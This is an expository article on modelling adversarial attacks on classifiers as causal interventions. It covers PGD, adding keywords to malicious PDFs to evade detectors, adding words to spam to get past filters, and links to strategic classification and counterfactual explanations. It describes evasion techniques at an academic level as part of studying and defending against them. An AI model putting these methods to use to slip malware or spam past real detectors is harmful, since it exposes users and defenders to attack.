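# Using causal models to explain adversarial attacks on machine learning systems

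## What are an adversarial attack and a causal model?

An adversarial attack on a machine learning system is a deliberate change to the system's inputs or training data that makes it give a wrong output. In the best-known cases, someone alters a photograph's pixels too slightly for a viewer to notice, and a network that had recognised the animal in it now names a different one. Malware detectors, spam filters and language models are vulnerable to other forms of attack. Some researchers study these attacks with causal models, which statisticians and computer scientists developed to work out what happens when one part of a system is changed from outside. The two fields developed separately and use different vocabularies, so this section explains them one at a time.

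### Attacks on classifiers

A classifier is a function f that assigns each input x one of k labels, f(x). If the input is an image, x is a list of pixel values. Training adjusts the function's parameters θ to make a loss L(θ, x, y) small on average over many examples. The loss is high when the model gives little weight to the correct label y.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that the model misclassifies it, even though its true label is unchanged. If someone repaints a picture of a panda until it shows a vulture, and the classifier labels it "vulture", the classifier is correct and the picture is not an adversarial example. Keeping the change small is the usual way to preserve the true label. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses a definition in which the original and altered inputs can be so close that they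 look identical to a person.

Two papers that first appeared in 2013 reported the discovery. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradient descent to get malicious PDF files past several kinds of detector, including neural networks. Earlier work had evaded only linear classifiers and others with similarly simple decision boundaries. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which went online that December, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the effect in image recognition and coined the term "adversarial example". For every network they studied and every image they tried, they could find a barely visible change that made the network misclassify the image. After such changes, every photograph in one varied set was classified as an ostrich, though all had been correctly recognised before.

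Two of their findings constrain any explanation. The first is that random noise does not have the same effect as an adversarial change. When they added enough noise to make handwritten digits hardly readable, the classifier still got 51% of them right, but it got none of the adversarial digits right. The direction of the change evidently matters far more than its size. The second is that adversarial examples carry over from one network to another. Examples built against one small network made a second, with fewer units, err 20.3% of the time, while random noise of greater magnitude caused it no errors. Many of the examples also fooled networks trained on separate data, which is hard to attribute to a peculiarity of one training run. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers have the same problem, so depth is not the cause.

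A system's vulnerability depends on what its attacker can do, so security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023) argue in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* that a security study must specify what the model is secure against, and sometimes to what degree.

The PDF experiment gives a concrete example of a threat model. The detector counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file, and the attacker wanted a malicious file to pass as legitimate. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt it, but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only raise keyword counts, up to a set total. Biggio and colleagues tested one attacker who had the trained model and another who knew the type of detector and the features it used, but had to train a substitute on 100 sample files and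 attack that instead. Five to ten added keywords were enough to get almost any malicious file past a linear detector, and the attacker with the substitute did only slightly worse.

That attack takes place at test time, after training has ended. Poisoning attacks instead tamper with the training data. A backdoor attack, for instance, does this to plant a hidden trigger in the model. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; journal article 2014) also sorts attacks by the harm they do. An attack on integrity gets malicious inputs accepted, and an attack on availability shuts legitimate users out. An attack on privacy extracts confidential information from the classifier, such as an enrolled user's fingerprint or, in membership inference, the fact that a particular record was in the training data. It need not cause any error.

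### Computing an attack

Finding an adversarial example is an optimisation problem, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that became standard. Let S be the set of perturbations that the threat model permits. For an input x with correct label y, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that does the most damage:

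maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

For images, S is often the set of all changes that alter each pixel by at most a small amount ε. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label solves a similar problem. *Wild Patterns* (2017) covers both problems and also formulates poisoning as an optimisation problem.

Nobody can solve the problem exactly for a large network, so attackers approximate. The usual method is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

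1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel, its sign indicates whether brightening or darkening that pixel would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel has strayed more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
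5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

Each round computes x_new = Π(x_old + α · sign(∇L)), where ∇L is the gradient and Π the projection. The name includes "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending its negative. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of full size ε, which can be enough to fool a network that wasn't trained to resist attacks. It cut the accuracy of one digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained in the ordinary way from 99.2% to 6.4%.

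A gradient attack can also fail for reasons that have little to do with how secure the model is. In the PDF experiment, neural networks at first looked much more robust than the other detectors. Their output was nearly flat over much of the input space, so the gradient gave the attack no direction to follow. The attack made progress again when Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the file towards regions with many legitimate files.

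The same formula also gives a defence, adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacked inputs with their correct labels. At each step, the trainer runs the attack against the current model, then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the inputs the attack found. The aim is to find the θ that minimises the maximum loss in S, averaged over the data.

The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Mądry and colleagues reported it for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training. When the attacker could shift each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255, the same network's accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8%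 under twenty. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, because a stronger attack may exist. Mądry and colleagues did have some evidence that PGD comes close to the worst result a gradient-based attack can achieve. They restarted it 100,000 times around each of a few images, and the losses it reached clustered tightly, though they conceded that isolated worse points could still exist.

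### Causal models

The standard guarantees of machine learning assume that a model's inputs will come from the same distribution as its training data. An attacker deliberately breaks this assumption. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) describes adversarial perturbations as small, targeted violations of it. The paper argues more generally that statistical association cannot reliably predict the result of intervening. For example, open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop the rain.

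A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes and some noise, together with a rule for what happens when someone sets a variable from outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl built a general theory of causation on it, which Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, summarises. In the notation of Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, each variable has an equation of the form

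X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i)

where PA_i ("parents") are the direct causes of X_i and U_i is noise, standing for everything the model leaves out. The sign := marks an assignment. The right-hand side produces the left, and one may not turn the equation round as one could in algebra. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph. Researchers commonly assume that the arrows form no loops and that the noise terms are independent of one another, which rules out hidden common causes.

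An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X from outside, so its usual causes no longer affect it. It replaces the equation for X with X := x, removes the arrows that point into X, and leaves the other equations unchanged. A soft intervention changes the rule that determines a variable instead of fixing its value. For example, if smoking became more shameful, people would still decide for themselves whether to smoke, but they would decide differently.

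Three variables are enough to show that seeing that X has some value can lead to a different prediction than setting X to that value. *Confounding*, an online note, discusses a 1986 study of kidney-stone treatments in London hospitals. The figures below come from a textbook exercise on the same theme, Manning's *Solutions to exercises in chapter 2*. Let Z be the size of a patient's stone, X the treatment and Y recovery. Stone size affects both which treatment a patient gets and how likely the patient is to recover, and treatment also affects recovery. The graph therefore has the arrows Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y.

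| Stone size (Z) | Recovery with treatment B | Share among patients who got B | Share among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 62% | 23% | 49% |
| Small | 87% | 77% | 51% |

Among the patients who in fact received B, the recovery rate is

P(Y | X = B) = 0.62 × 0.23 + 0.87 × 0.77 ≈ 0.81

If the hospital gave B to everyone, stone sizes would follow the last column instead:

P(Y | do(X = B)) = 0.62 × 0.49 + 0.87 × 0.51 ≈ 0.75

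Treatment B is equally effective for each stone size in both lines. It looked better in the records because it mostly went to the easy cases. In general, the first sum weights each stone size z by P(z | x) and the second by P(z), because the intervention breaks the link between stone size and treatment x.

Stone size is a confounder here. A confounder is a common cause of two variables. It makes them correlate even when neither causes the other, and when one does cause the other, as here, it distorts the apparent strength of the effect. A fair comparison of treatments uses the average causal effect, which is the difference in the mean outcome when a variable is set by intervention to one value rather than another. For a drug T and recovery Y, Khamseh (2023), in *Methods for Causal Inference*, writes it as P(Y = 1 | do(T = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(T = 0)). In the textbook exercise, 83% of patients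 would recover if everyone received treatment A, and the average causal effect of choosing A over B is about 8 percentage points.

A collider is a common effect of two variables, and the two become correlated once its value is known. Suppose a mail filter quarantines every message that has a forged sender or an infected attachment. Across all mail, the two faults may be unrelated. Inside the quarantine folder, any message without an infected attachment must have a forged sender, so the absence of one fault predicts the other. *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* explains that adjusting for a collider introduces a bias, unlike adjusting for stone size, which removed one from the comparison of treatments. Someone who has only the data and no causal graph may not know whether an adjustment removes a bias or adds one.

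Interventions concern what would happen in general, whereas a counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a single case if one variable had been different. Computing a counterfactual takes three steps, which Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate with the model Y := 3X + U, where the noise U averages zero. Suppose X was 2 and Y was 6.5.

1. Infer the noise. Since 3 × 2 = 6, U must have been 0.5.
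2. Intervene, setting X to 1.
3. Recompute Y with the same noise: 3 × 1 + 0.5 = 3.5.

For a new case, we could predict only that Y would be around 3 under do(X = 1). The counterfactual gives exactly 3.5 because we can infer this case's noise from the observation.

### Two questions about an attack

The first step in a causal analysis of an attack is to find which of the changed features produced the error. An analyst can test this by taking the attacked input, putting one feature back to its original value and running the same model again. This makes a trained classifier easier to study than a patient, since nobody can go back and give the patient the other treatment. Some critics call counterfactuals unscientific because that second outcome can't be observed.

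The PDF detector is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere. The attack therefore raised the count of the keyword that moved the score furthest towards "legitimate", and turned to the next keyword only when that count had reached its cap. In most cases the first keyword was /Linearized.

The model responded to those features because they were correlated with legitimate files in its training data. Biggio and colleagues observed that the keywords the attack most often added occur mainly in legitimate files, but anyone can insert them into a malicious one, and the correlation fails once an attacker does. A statistical link that does not persist when someone sets the feature from outside is called a spurious correlation. Liu and colleagues describe the same risk in image recognition, where a model may tell sea turtles from tortoises by the blue water behind them. It is much less clear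 whether spurious correlations also explain imperceptible attacks on images, because there the attacker changes thousands of pixels at once, none of which corresponds to a named feature.

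## How can an attack be described as an intervention in a causal graph?

In the PDF experiment, the attacker could add keywords to a file but could not safely remove them. An analyst can represent such a limit in a causal graph by drawing what the attacker can change as variables and treating the attack as an intervention on them. The graph then shows which other variables the attack changes.

### The causes an attacker can set

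In *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020) sort the causes of an input X into three groups. Y is the label the classifier has to predict, M contains the causes that someone can artificially manipulate in the application at hand, and Z contains the rest. Each has an arrow into X. For a handwritten digit, Y is the number, Z includes the writer's style, and M includes rotating the image or shifting it sideways.

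On this definition, specifying a valid attack means specifying which variables the attacker can set. The attacker may reset M but must leave Y as it was, along with Z, which nobody can change. The three variables then produce the altered input.

Their definition excludes interventions on Y, or on anything that causes Y, for a different reason. These interventions change the right answer, as repainting the panda into a vulture would. *Where and How to Attack?* (2023) has a similar rule for problems with several variables. The attacker may not intervene on Y or its parents, only on Y's children (its direct effects) and its co-parents (the other direct causes of those children).

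Applying that rule requires care in choosing the graph's variables. Suppose a lender's model predicts whether applicants will repay a loan, and income is one cause of repayment. An applicant who finds a better-paid job has changed a parent of Y, so the model should raise her score. An applicant who lies on the form has changed only the recorded income, which doesn't affect repayment. Only the lie is an attack, but a graph with a single income variable can't distinguish it from the new job.

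An intervention on M also cuts M off from its own causes, which can remove a relationship between M and Y that was present in the training data. For example, if photographers mostly shoot fishing boats at dawn, the lighting is correlated with the label, but that correlation disappears once an attacker sets the lighting. The arrows into X remain, and the same function still turns a digit, a style and a rotation into an image. Changing how one variable arises leaves the other mechanisms unchanged, a property called modularity. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) states a stronger version, in which a change to one mechanism also gives no information about the others.

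Modularity helps a defender because most of what a model has learned about the data still applies under attack. But *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) warns that nobody can expect a machine trained in one environment to perform well in a changed one without a way to identify the localised change.

Zhang and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show what a defender gains. Let K be a co-parent that the classifier can observe, so that Y and K both cause X, and let Y and K be independent. Then

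P(y | x, k) = P(y) P(k) P(x | y, k) / Σ P(y′) P(k) P(x | y′, k)

where the sum runs over all labels y′. An attacker who intervenes on K changes P(k) and nothing else, and P(k) cancels. A classifier that has learned P(y) and P(x | y, k) perfectly therefore needs no correction.

The cancellation fails if the attacker uses the label to choose K, because P(k) then becomes P(k | y), which can differ between labels. Most attackers do use the label. Spammers alter only spam, and PGD computes its perturbation from the correct label and the model's gradient. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their method for manipulations that don't depend on the class. Their graph therefore leaves out gradient-based attacks, which researchers study most and which depend on both the label and the victim model. Zhang and colleagues also doubt that such attacks are always valid, since a manipulation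 that depends on Y may change the true label. That seems too strict as a general rule, because a spammer's choice depends on Y and the message is still spam afterwards.

### A variable for the perturbation

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, a separate paper with one author in common, bring those attacks in by giving the perturbation a variable of its own. Their graph has these arrows:

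- C → X ← S. The content C and the style S produce the clean input X. Style covers every cause of the image that has no bearing on the label, and it is independent of content.
- C → Y. Content determines the label.
- X, Y, θ → E. The perturbation E depends on the clean input, the label and the model's parameters θ.
- X, E → X̃. The clean input and the perturbation together make the perturbed input X̃, which the model receives.

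They drew the graph from background knowledge, because methods that infer graphs from data struggle with anything as high-dimensional as an image.

In the earlier graph the label causes the image, whereas here content causes both. *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (2021) treats the image as a cause of the label, and counts a perturbation as valid only if it leaves the causal effect P(Y | do(X = x)) unchanged. Each arrangement suits some data. For example, a writer decides on a 7 before drawing it, while an annotator looks at a photograph before labeling it. The arrangements make different assumptions about how the data were produced, and they lead to different tests of whether an attack is valid.

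The equation for the perturbation is

E := g(X, Y, θ, U)

where U is noise, such as the random starting point in PGD. The intervention do(E = 0) switches the perturbation off, so X̃ equals X and the graph generates natural data. An attacker replaces g with a search:

E := the permitted perturbation e that maximises ℓ(h(X + e; θ), Y)

h is the classifier and ℓ is its loss. The maximisation is the same one that PGD approximates, but here it is one equation in a structural causal model.

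The attack is a soft intervention because the search gives a different result for each image. Under the definition in *Scalable and Versatile Identification for Hierarchical Structural Causal Models* (2026), a soft intervention also cannot create new causal connections. The graph must therefore include the arrows into E from the start, even though they have no effect while E is zero.

The attack yields a joint distribution of perturbed inputs and labels, P_θ(X̃, Y), which *CausalAdv* calls the adversarial distribution. Unlike the natural distribution, it depends on the model's parameters θ, so it differs between models and shifts whenever training changes θ. Adversarial training therefore has to run its attack again at every step. The paper attributes models' vulnerability to attack to spurious correlations between style and label.

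### The attacker's knowledge as arrows

The arrows into E show what the attacker's choice depends on. A graph with fewer of these arrows represents an attacker who knows less or uses less of what he knows.

| Causes of E | Kind of attack |
|---|---|
| X, Y and θ | White-box: the attacker computes the perturbation from the model's own parameters |
| X and Y | Black-box: the attacker works without the model |
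| Y and θ | Universal: the attacker reuses one perturbation on many inputs |

A perturbation that is the same for every class as well as every image would need the arrow from Y deleted too.

The black-box row is too simple. Black-box evasion attacks use query access, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists among an attacker's capabilities. The attacker submits inputs to a model and receives labels or confidence scores. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) separates attacks that improve an input through repeated queries from attacks that use a substitute model trained on available data. With queries, θ determines the model's outputs and those outputs shape the perturbation, so θ still causes E, but only through the labels or scores the attacker receives.

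Deleting the edge θ → E describes an attacker who uses a substitute model and never queries the target. The perturbation and θ can still be related. If both models learned from similar data, the data are a common cause of their parameters, which would help explain why adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. The CausalAdv graph lacks the variable for the data that is needed to represent such an attack.

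In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages from before May 2004 and estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, because so much spam already contained them. Adding words that are much more frequent in ordinary English than in spam worked better, and also required no access to the filter. With the best source of English for each filter, 112 words were enough against one and 149 against the other.

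An attacker who could send test messages did far better. He first found a message that the filter only just blocked, then added one dictionary word at a time and noted which words let it through. A refined version of the search picked out the most effective words, and 30 words were enough against either filter.

### A spam filter with two features

As a simple example, suppose a spam filter looks at only two features, and spam and legitimate mail are equally common. The first feature, L, is a link to the payload, which is the page or file the spammer wants people to open. The second, B, is business wording.

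| | Spam | Legitimate mail |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a payload link (L = 1) | 80% | 20% |
| Contains business wording (B = 1) | 10% | 90% |

In the graph, arrows run from the class Y to the features L and B, and from both features to the filter's decision. L and B have no arrow between them and are independent given the class. One of Lowd and Meek's filters, a naive Bayes classifier, makes the same assumption about nearly 290,000 features.

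Take a spam message with a link and no business wording. By Bayes' rule,

P(spam | L = 1, B = 0) = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.36 / 0.37 ≈ 97.3%

The spammer now pastes in a paragraph about invoices and quarterly meetings, which is do(B = 1). Nothing leads from B to L, so the link stays where it was. Nothing leads from B to Y either, so the message is still spam and the attack is valid. The filter calculates

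P(spam | L = 1, B = 1) = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.13 ≈ 30.8%

This figure is correct for untouched mail, where about 31% of messages with a link and business wording are spam. It does not apply to a message whose business wording someone planted. If someone had inserted business wording into every message, the wording would carry no information about whether a message was spam, and the correct probability of spam for a message with a link would be 80%.

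To see what happens to the filter as a whole, let it block every message that is more likely spam than not:

| Link | Business wording | Probability of spam | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 97.3% | Block |
| No | No | 69.2% | Block |
| Yes | Yes | 30.8% | Deliver |
| No | Yes | 2.7% | Deliver |

The filter's decision depends on the wording alone, because the link is never strong enough evidence to change the decision. The filter therefore catches the 90% of spam that has no business wording, but it catches none once spammers add that wording to every message. A filter that uses only the link catches 80% of spam both before and after the attack.

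When nobody is attacking, the safer filter classifies 80% of all messages correctly, compared with 90% for the filter with both features. It also blocks 20% of legitimate mail instead of 10%. Under attack, the two-feature filter classifies only 45% of messages correctly, because it lets all the spam through and still blocks 10% of legitimate mail.

Across all mail, this attack is a soft intervention because spammers set B to 1 in spam, while B keeps its old rule in other messages. The manipulation therefore depends on the label, a kind of manipulation that Zhang, Zhang and Li left for future work.

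The graph does not show that the link is a safer feature than the wording. Both are effects of Y, and do(L = 0) is as valid an intervention as do(B = 1). If spammers removed their links, the link-only filter would catch no spam, while the filter with both features would still catch 90%. Spammers keep the links because spam without them earns nothing, but the graph does not represent this incentive.

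### What the graph adds to a threat model, and what it lacks

A threat model written in words, such as NIST's, classifies attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Some of these categories translate directly into a graph. Control over test data becomes permission to set M or to replace the equation for E, and knowledge of the model becomes the arrow from θ.

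The graph and its probabilities let the analyst work out the consequences of an attacker's capability. Knowing only that the attacker can edit the text of a message, the analyst could not tell that detection will fall from 90% to 0%, or that a different filter would be unaffected. Drawing the graph also requires the analyst to decide whether each editable variable is upstream of the true label.

Some attacker capabilities, such as control over training data, have no counterpart in either graph. The CausalAdv graph has no arrow into the parameters θ, so it can represent poisoning only if we add the training data as a cause of θ.

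It also omits what the attacker gains and loses. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, model a spammer and a filter with an influence diagram, a graph with nodes for each side's decisions and for what each side gains or loses. In their experiment on 4,601 emails, the spammer could add at most one word to a message. He lost 5 units if the filter caught the message and 0.5 units for adding a word. He attacked only when doing so raised his expected gain. The same calculation would explain why spammers in the two-feature example add business wording and keep the link. It could also show that an attacker has no reason to make some damaging intervention because he would lose more than he gained.

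A second kind of restriction excludes impossible changes. *CaFA* (2025) describes attacks on models that classify rows of a database, where many altered rows could not exist in reality. Its method rules out changes that break the database's constraints, some of which it extracts automatically from the data. Within those limits, it tries to change few features, and to change them only slightly. An analyst could add such constraints to the set of permitted perturbations, but would have to get them from outside the graph.

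Suppose the filter's owner responds by retraining on mail in which all the spam contains business wording. A message with a link and business wording now has an 82% probability of being spam (0.8 / 0.98), and any message without the wording must be legitimate. The new filter blocks messages that have both features and again catches 80% of spam. Frequent retraining was also effective in Lowd and Meek's preliminary tests. But if the spammers go back to their old messages, only 8% of spam has both features, and the other 92% gets through.

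One way to model such a sequence is to let the two sides take turns, each choosing its best response to the other's last move. Naveiro and colleagues trace this approach to a 2004 paper by Dalvi and others, but object that it assumes each side knows all the other's parameters. They instead represent the defender's uncertainty about the spammer's gains, costs and beliefs as probability distributions, and simulate the attacks a spammer would choose given values drawn from those distributions.

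*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) includes strategic responses in the causal model. It distinguishes interventions made after everyone has chosen a policy from interventions that people know about when choosing. In the paper's example, going to university can signal to a firm that a worker is hard-working. If someone secretly forces the worker to attend, the firm's hiring rule stays the same. If a publicly known lottery decides who attends, a degree no longer signals anything, and the firm's best rule is to offer the worker a job whether or not they attended.

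The fall in detection from 90% to 0% is an effect of the first kind, because the filter's owner has not yet reacted. An ordinary causal graph can express only this kind of effect, because it doesn't include anyone who could react. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework so that each participant responds only to the interventions they can see, which suits attacks that a defender discovers late or not at all.

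## When does a change to the input count as an attack?

A rejected loan applicant may want to know what would have got her the loan, while a cheat may want to trick the same model into lending. Both are looking for a small change to the input that flips the output. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives an example of each. The applicant might learn that the model would have accepted her with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. This is a counterfactual explanation, which explains a decision by presenting the closest input that would have changed it. She might also learn that the model accepts her if she claims two more pets than she has, which is an adversarial example. Computing a counterfactual explanation doesn't require a structural causal model, despite the name.

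### One search, two results

Both can come out of the same optimisation problem:

minimise d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y_des) over all inputs x′

Here d measures how far the new input x′ is from the original x, d′ measures how far the model's output is from the desired output y_des, and λ sets the balance between the two. Because adversarial examples and counterfactuals share this mathematics, a 2017 paper by Wachter and others described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name". Other researchers distinguish them by the user's purpose, or by whether the features mean anything to a person.

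Freiesleben rejects these proposals. Purpose doesn't separate adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations, because someone may want an explanation in order to cheat. Meaningful features don't separate them either, because researchers have attacked models that use salaries and ages, and have produced counterfactual explanations for images. He instead imagines a classifier that is always right. For a picture of a 3, the search would still find a similar picture that the classifier labels 9. This would be a good counterfactual explanation but not an adversarial example, because the picture really would show a 9. He concludes that a model must misclassify an adversarial example but need not misclassify a counterfactual explanation.

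He adds a smaller difference, which is that an attack only has to be close enough to the original input, while an explanation should be as close as possible. If an explanation also changed the applicant's gender, which the model ignored, she would wrongly conclude that gender had mattered.

The same search tends to yield explanations for loans and attacks for photographs. Freiesleben attributes this to the fact that training images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, with images of different classes far apart. The nearest input that the model labels differently is therefore likely to fall outside the regions covered by the training data, and its label is likely to be wrong.

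The definition therefore depends on the true label of a made-up input. Freiesleben concedes that he has no formal account of misclassification, and suggests that a causal model could supply one. An adversarial example would be a small change to causally irrelevant features that flips the prediction. An applicant's number of pets has no effect on repayment, so changing it should not change the decision. An analyst could see this without the whole causal graph. Pixels are harder, and he suspects that causal models may not be suitable for describing them. It might help to use higher-level variables, such as objects, that the pixels jointly determine.

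His suggestion covers the pet example but would miss some errors. Suppose a model gives too much weight to income, which does affect repayment, and treats a small raise as proof that an applicant will repay. She gets the raise and the loan, then defaults because the raise was too small to change the outcome. To classify such a case, we have to know how the change affected the label, and we can't learn that from a list of relevant features.

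In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain image classifiers using projected gradient descent, the standard attack, but step towards a chosen label instead of away from the correct one. They add a penalty for changing spurious factors and a generative model that filters out meaningless noise. They acknowledge that the classifier may in fact rely on the factors they hold fixed. Holding them fixed may be sensible when the reader wants a realistic picture of what would have to differ, but it is a poor choice for someone investigating an attack, who most needs to know which spurious factors the classifier relies on.

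### Gaming and improvement

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, ask directly how a change to the input affects the label. They study people who adapt to a classifier to get a good result. Someone with features x takes the action a that maximises f(x + a) − c(a; x), the classifier's output minus the cost of the action. Δ(x) denotes her resulting features.

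Suppose an employer's model favours software engineers who contribute to open-source projects, and applicants start contributing more. If contributing makes people more skilled, the causal arrow runs from contributions to skill, and the applicants have improved. If skilled people merely tend to contribute, the arrow runs from skill to contributions, and the applicants have gamed the model by raising their scores without getting better at the job. The employer's records could look the same in both cases.

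For a person with features x, the improvement is

I(f; x) = E[Y_{X := Δ(x)} | X = x] − E[Y | X = x]

The first term is a causal counterfactual. It is the expected value of the label Y if she had set her features to Δ(x), given that they were in fact x. Miller and his co-authors average over the population and say that a classifier incentivises improvement if the average is above zero, and gaming otherwise. The individual version is more useful for studying attacks, because an average can hide a few people who gamed the classifier among many who improved. Their definition of gaming also covers responses that make the label worse, although they informally describe gaming as leaving the label unchanged.

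It would be convenient if an employer could prevent gaming just by using causal features, and if using other features always invited it. Miller and colleagues construct an example in which a classifier uses only a non-causal feature and people improve anyway. Let X be study, Y skill and Z a test score, with

X := U_X, Y := X + U_Y, Z := Y + U_Z

The employer looks only at Z. Suppose that raising study by a and the score by b takes effort ½(a² − 2ab + 2b²). Because of the middle term, making both changes together takes less effort than making them separately, as when study makes test preparation easier. The applicant's best response is a = 1 and b = 1, so her skill rises by 1. If the sign in front of 2ab is plus instead, her best response is a = −1 and b = 1. She studies less, puts the effort into the test and becomes less skilled. The graph and the classifier are the same in both cases, so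 an analyst also has to know how much effort the changes take.

Their main theorem concerns the difficulty of designing a classifier that makes people improve. Imagine a procedure that always finds such a classifier when one exists and reports failure when none does. Anyone who had it could work out the direction of every arrow in a causal graph, given only which variables are linked:

1. Pick two linked variables, A and B.
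2. Treat B as the label, and set the costs so that people can change A for free but can't afford to change anything else.
3. Ask the procedure for a classifier that makes people improve B.
4. If it finds one, changing A changes B, so the arrow runs from A to B. If it fails, the arrow runs from B to A.

Observational data generally can't determine these directions without further assumptions or experiments. The procedure would therefore have to solve a causal inference problem, even if its designer didn't think of it as one. The theorem assumes that for every arrow, some change to the cause raises the effect on average. This assumption fails, for example, if B = εA and ε averages zero, because A then affects how widely B varies but not its mean.

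A spam filter's owner isn't trying to reform spammers, so he doesn't need such a classifier. But he still needs part of the same causal knowledge, because he has to know which edits leave a message spam. The word "gaming" also doesn't settle who is in the wrong. Miller and colleagues note that it usually reflects the point of view of whoever runs the system, and that some scholars regard people's efforts to control decisions about themselves as legitimate.

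### What happens to the data

Improvement can hurt accuracy as much as gaming can, because a model that predicts the old label is wrong if the label changes. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) distinguishes two ways people's responses change the data.

If a model uses only features that are correlated with the label but don't affect it, people who change those features keep their old labels. Both the distribution of features, p(x), and the distribution of labels given those features, p(y | x), therefore change. If the model uses only causes of the label, such as income when predicting loan repayment, people who raise their income to a certain level repay as often as those who already earned that much. Then p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not, which statisticians call covariate shift. In this case, p(y | x) stays the same only if the causes missing from the model's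 input are independent of those it uses. It would change if, for example, thrifty people also tended to earn more.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld used two public datasets and simulated responses to test a method that allows for changes in the label. On the card-fraud data, ordinary training reached 66.7% accuracy, a method that anticipated people's responses but assumed fixed labels reached 78.4%, and their method reached 86.6%. On the spam data, the figures were 75.4%, 84.0% and 92.4%. They had deliberately included a causal feature in the spam data that helped within its usual range and did harm beyond it, and the fixed-label method pushed 7.2% of cases from a good label to a bad one. Because they also constructed the rule that assigned the new labels, the results show how much harm ignoring such changes can do, but not how common the changes are in real mail.

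In the two-feature spam filter, neither the link nor the business wording has an arrow into the class, so changing either one is gaming. When every spammer adds the wording, spam makes up a much larger share of the messages with both features, so p(y | x) changes, as Horowitz and Rosenfeld predict for features that don't cause the label.

Whether removing the link counts as an attack depends on how spam is defined. If "spam" means a message sent by a spammer, the message is still spam without its link. But a mail provider might define spam as a message that leads the reader to a harmful page. The link would then be a cause of the label, and removing it could make the message harmless, in which case a filter would be right to deliver it. Adding the wording is gaming under either definition, because the wording has no effect on the label.

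### When changing one feature changes another

Even if a change leaves the label alone, an attacker may be unable to make it. Suppose two features obey

X2 := 2·X1 + U

and a particular case has X1 = 10, X2 = 25 and therefore U = 5. Raising X1 by 1 forces X2 up by 2. The usual threat model for images allows every input within some distance ε of the original. With ε = 1 and ordinary straight-line distance, it gives the wrong answer for an attacker who can change only X1:

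| Altered input (X1, X2) | Distance from the original | What it takes to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| (11, 27) | 2.24 | Raise X1 by 1 |
| (11, 25) | 1 | Raise X1 by 1 and push X2 down by 2 |
| (10, 26) | 1 | Raise X2 by 1 |

The distance limit excludes the first input, the only one he can reach, and allows the two he can't.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, define a set of perturbations that respects such links. They add a small amount Δ_i to the equation for each feature, let the effects run through the model, and collect every result for which the vector Δ has length at most ε:

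B(x) = { CF(x, Δ) : ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε }

CF(x, Δ) is the counterfactual for this case under the intervention Δ. In the example, the circle of radius 1 becomes a long, tilted ellipse that reaches about 2.41 units in the direction in which both features rise together and about 0.41 units in the perpendicular direction. The ellipse has the same area as the circle, so the causal set is as large as the ordinary one but contains different inputs.

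The set also allows direct changes to X2, but they count toward the length of Δ, which can't exceed ε. The point (11, 25) is outside the set because it needs a Δ of length 2.24, but a larger ε would include it. Accordingly, Dominguez-Olmedo and his co-authors, whose example is income and savings, call a change that lowers income and raises savings "less likely" rather than impossible. To represent someone who can't change X2 directly, an analyst would have to set Δ_2 to zero.

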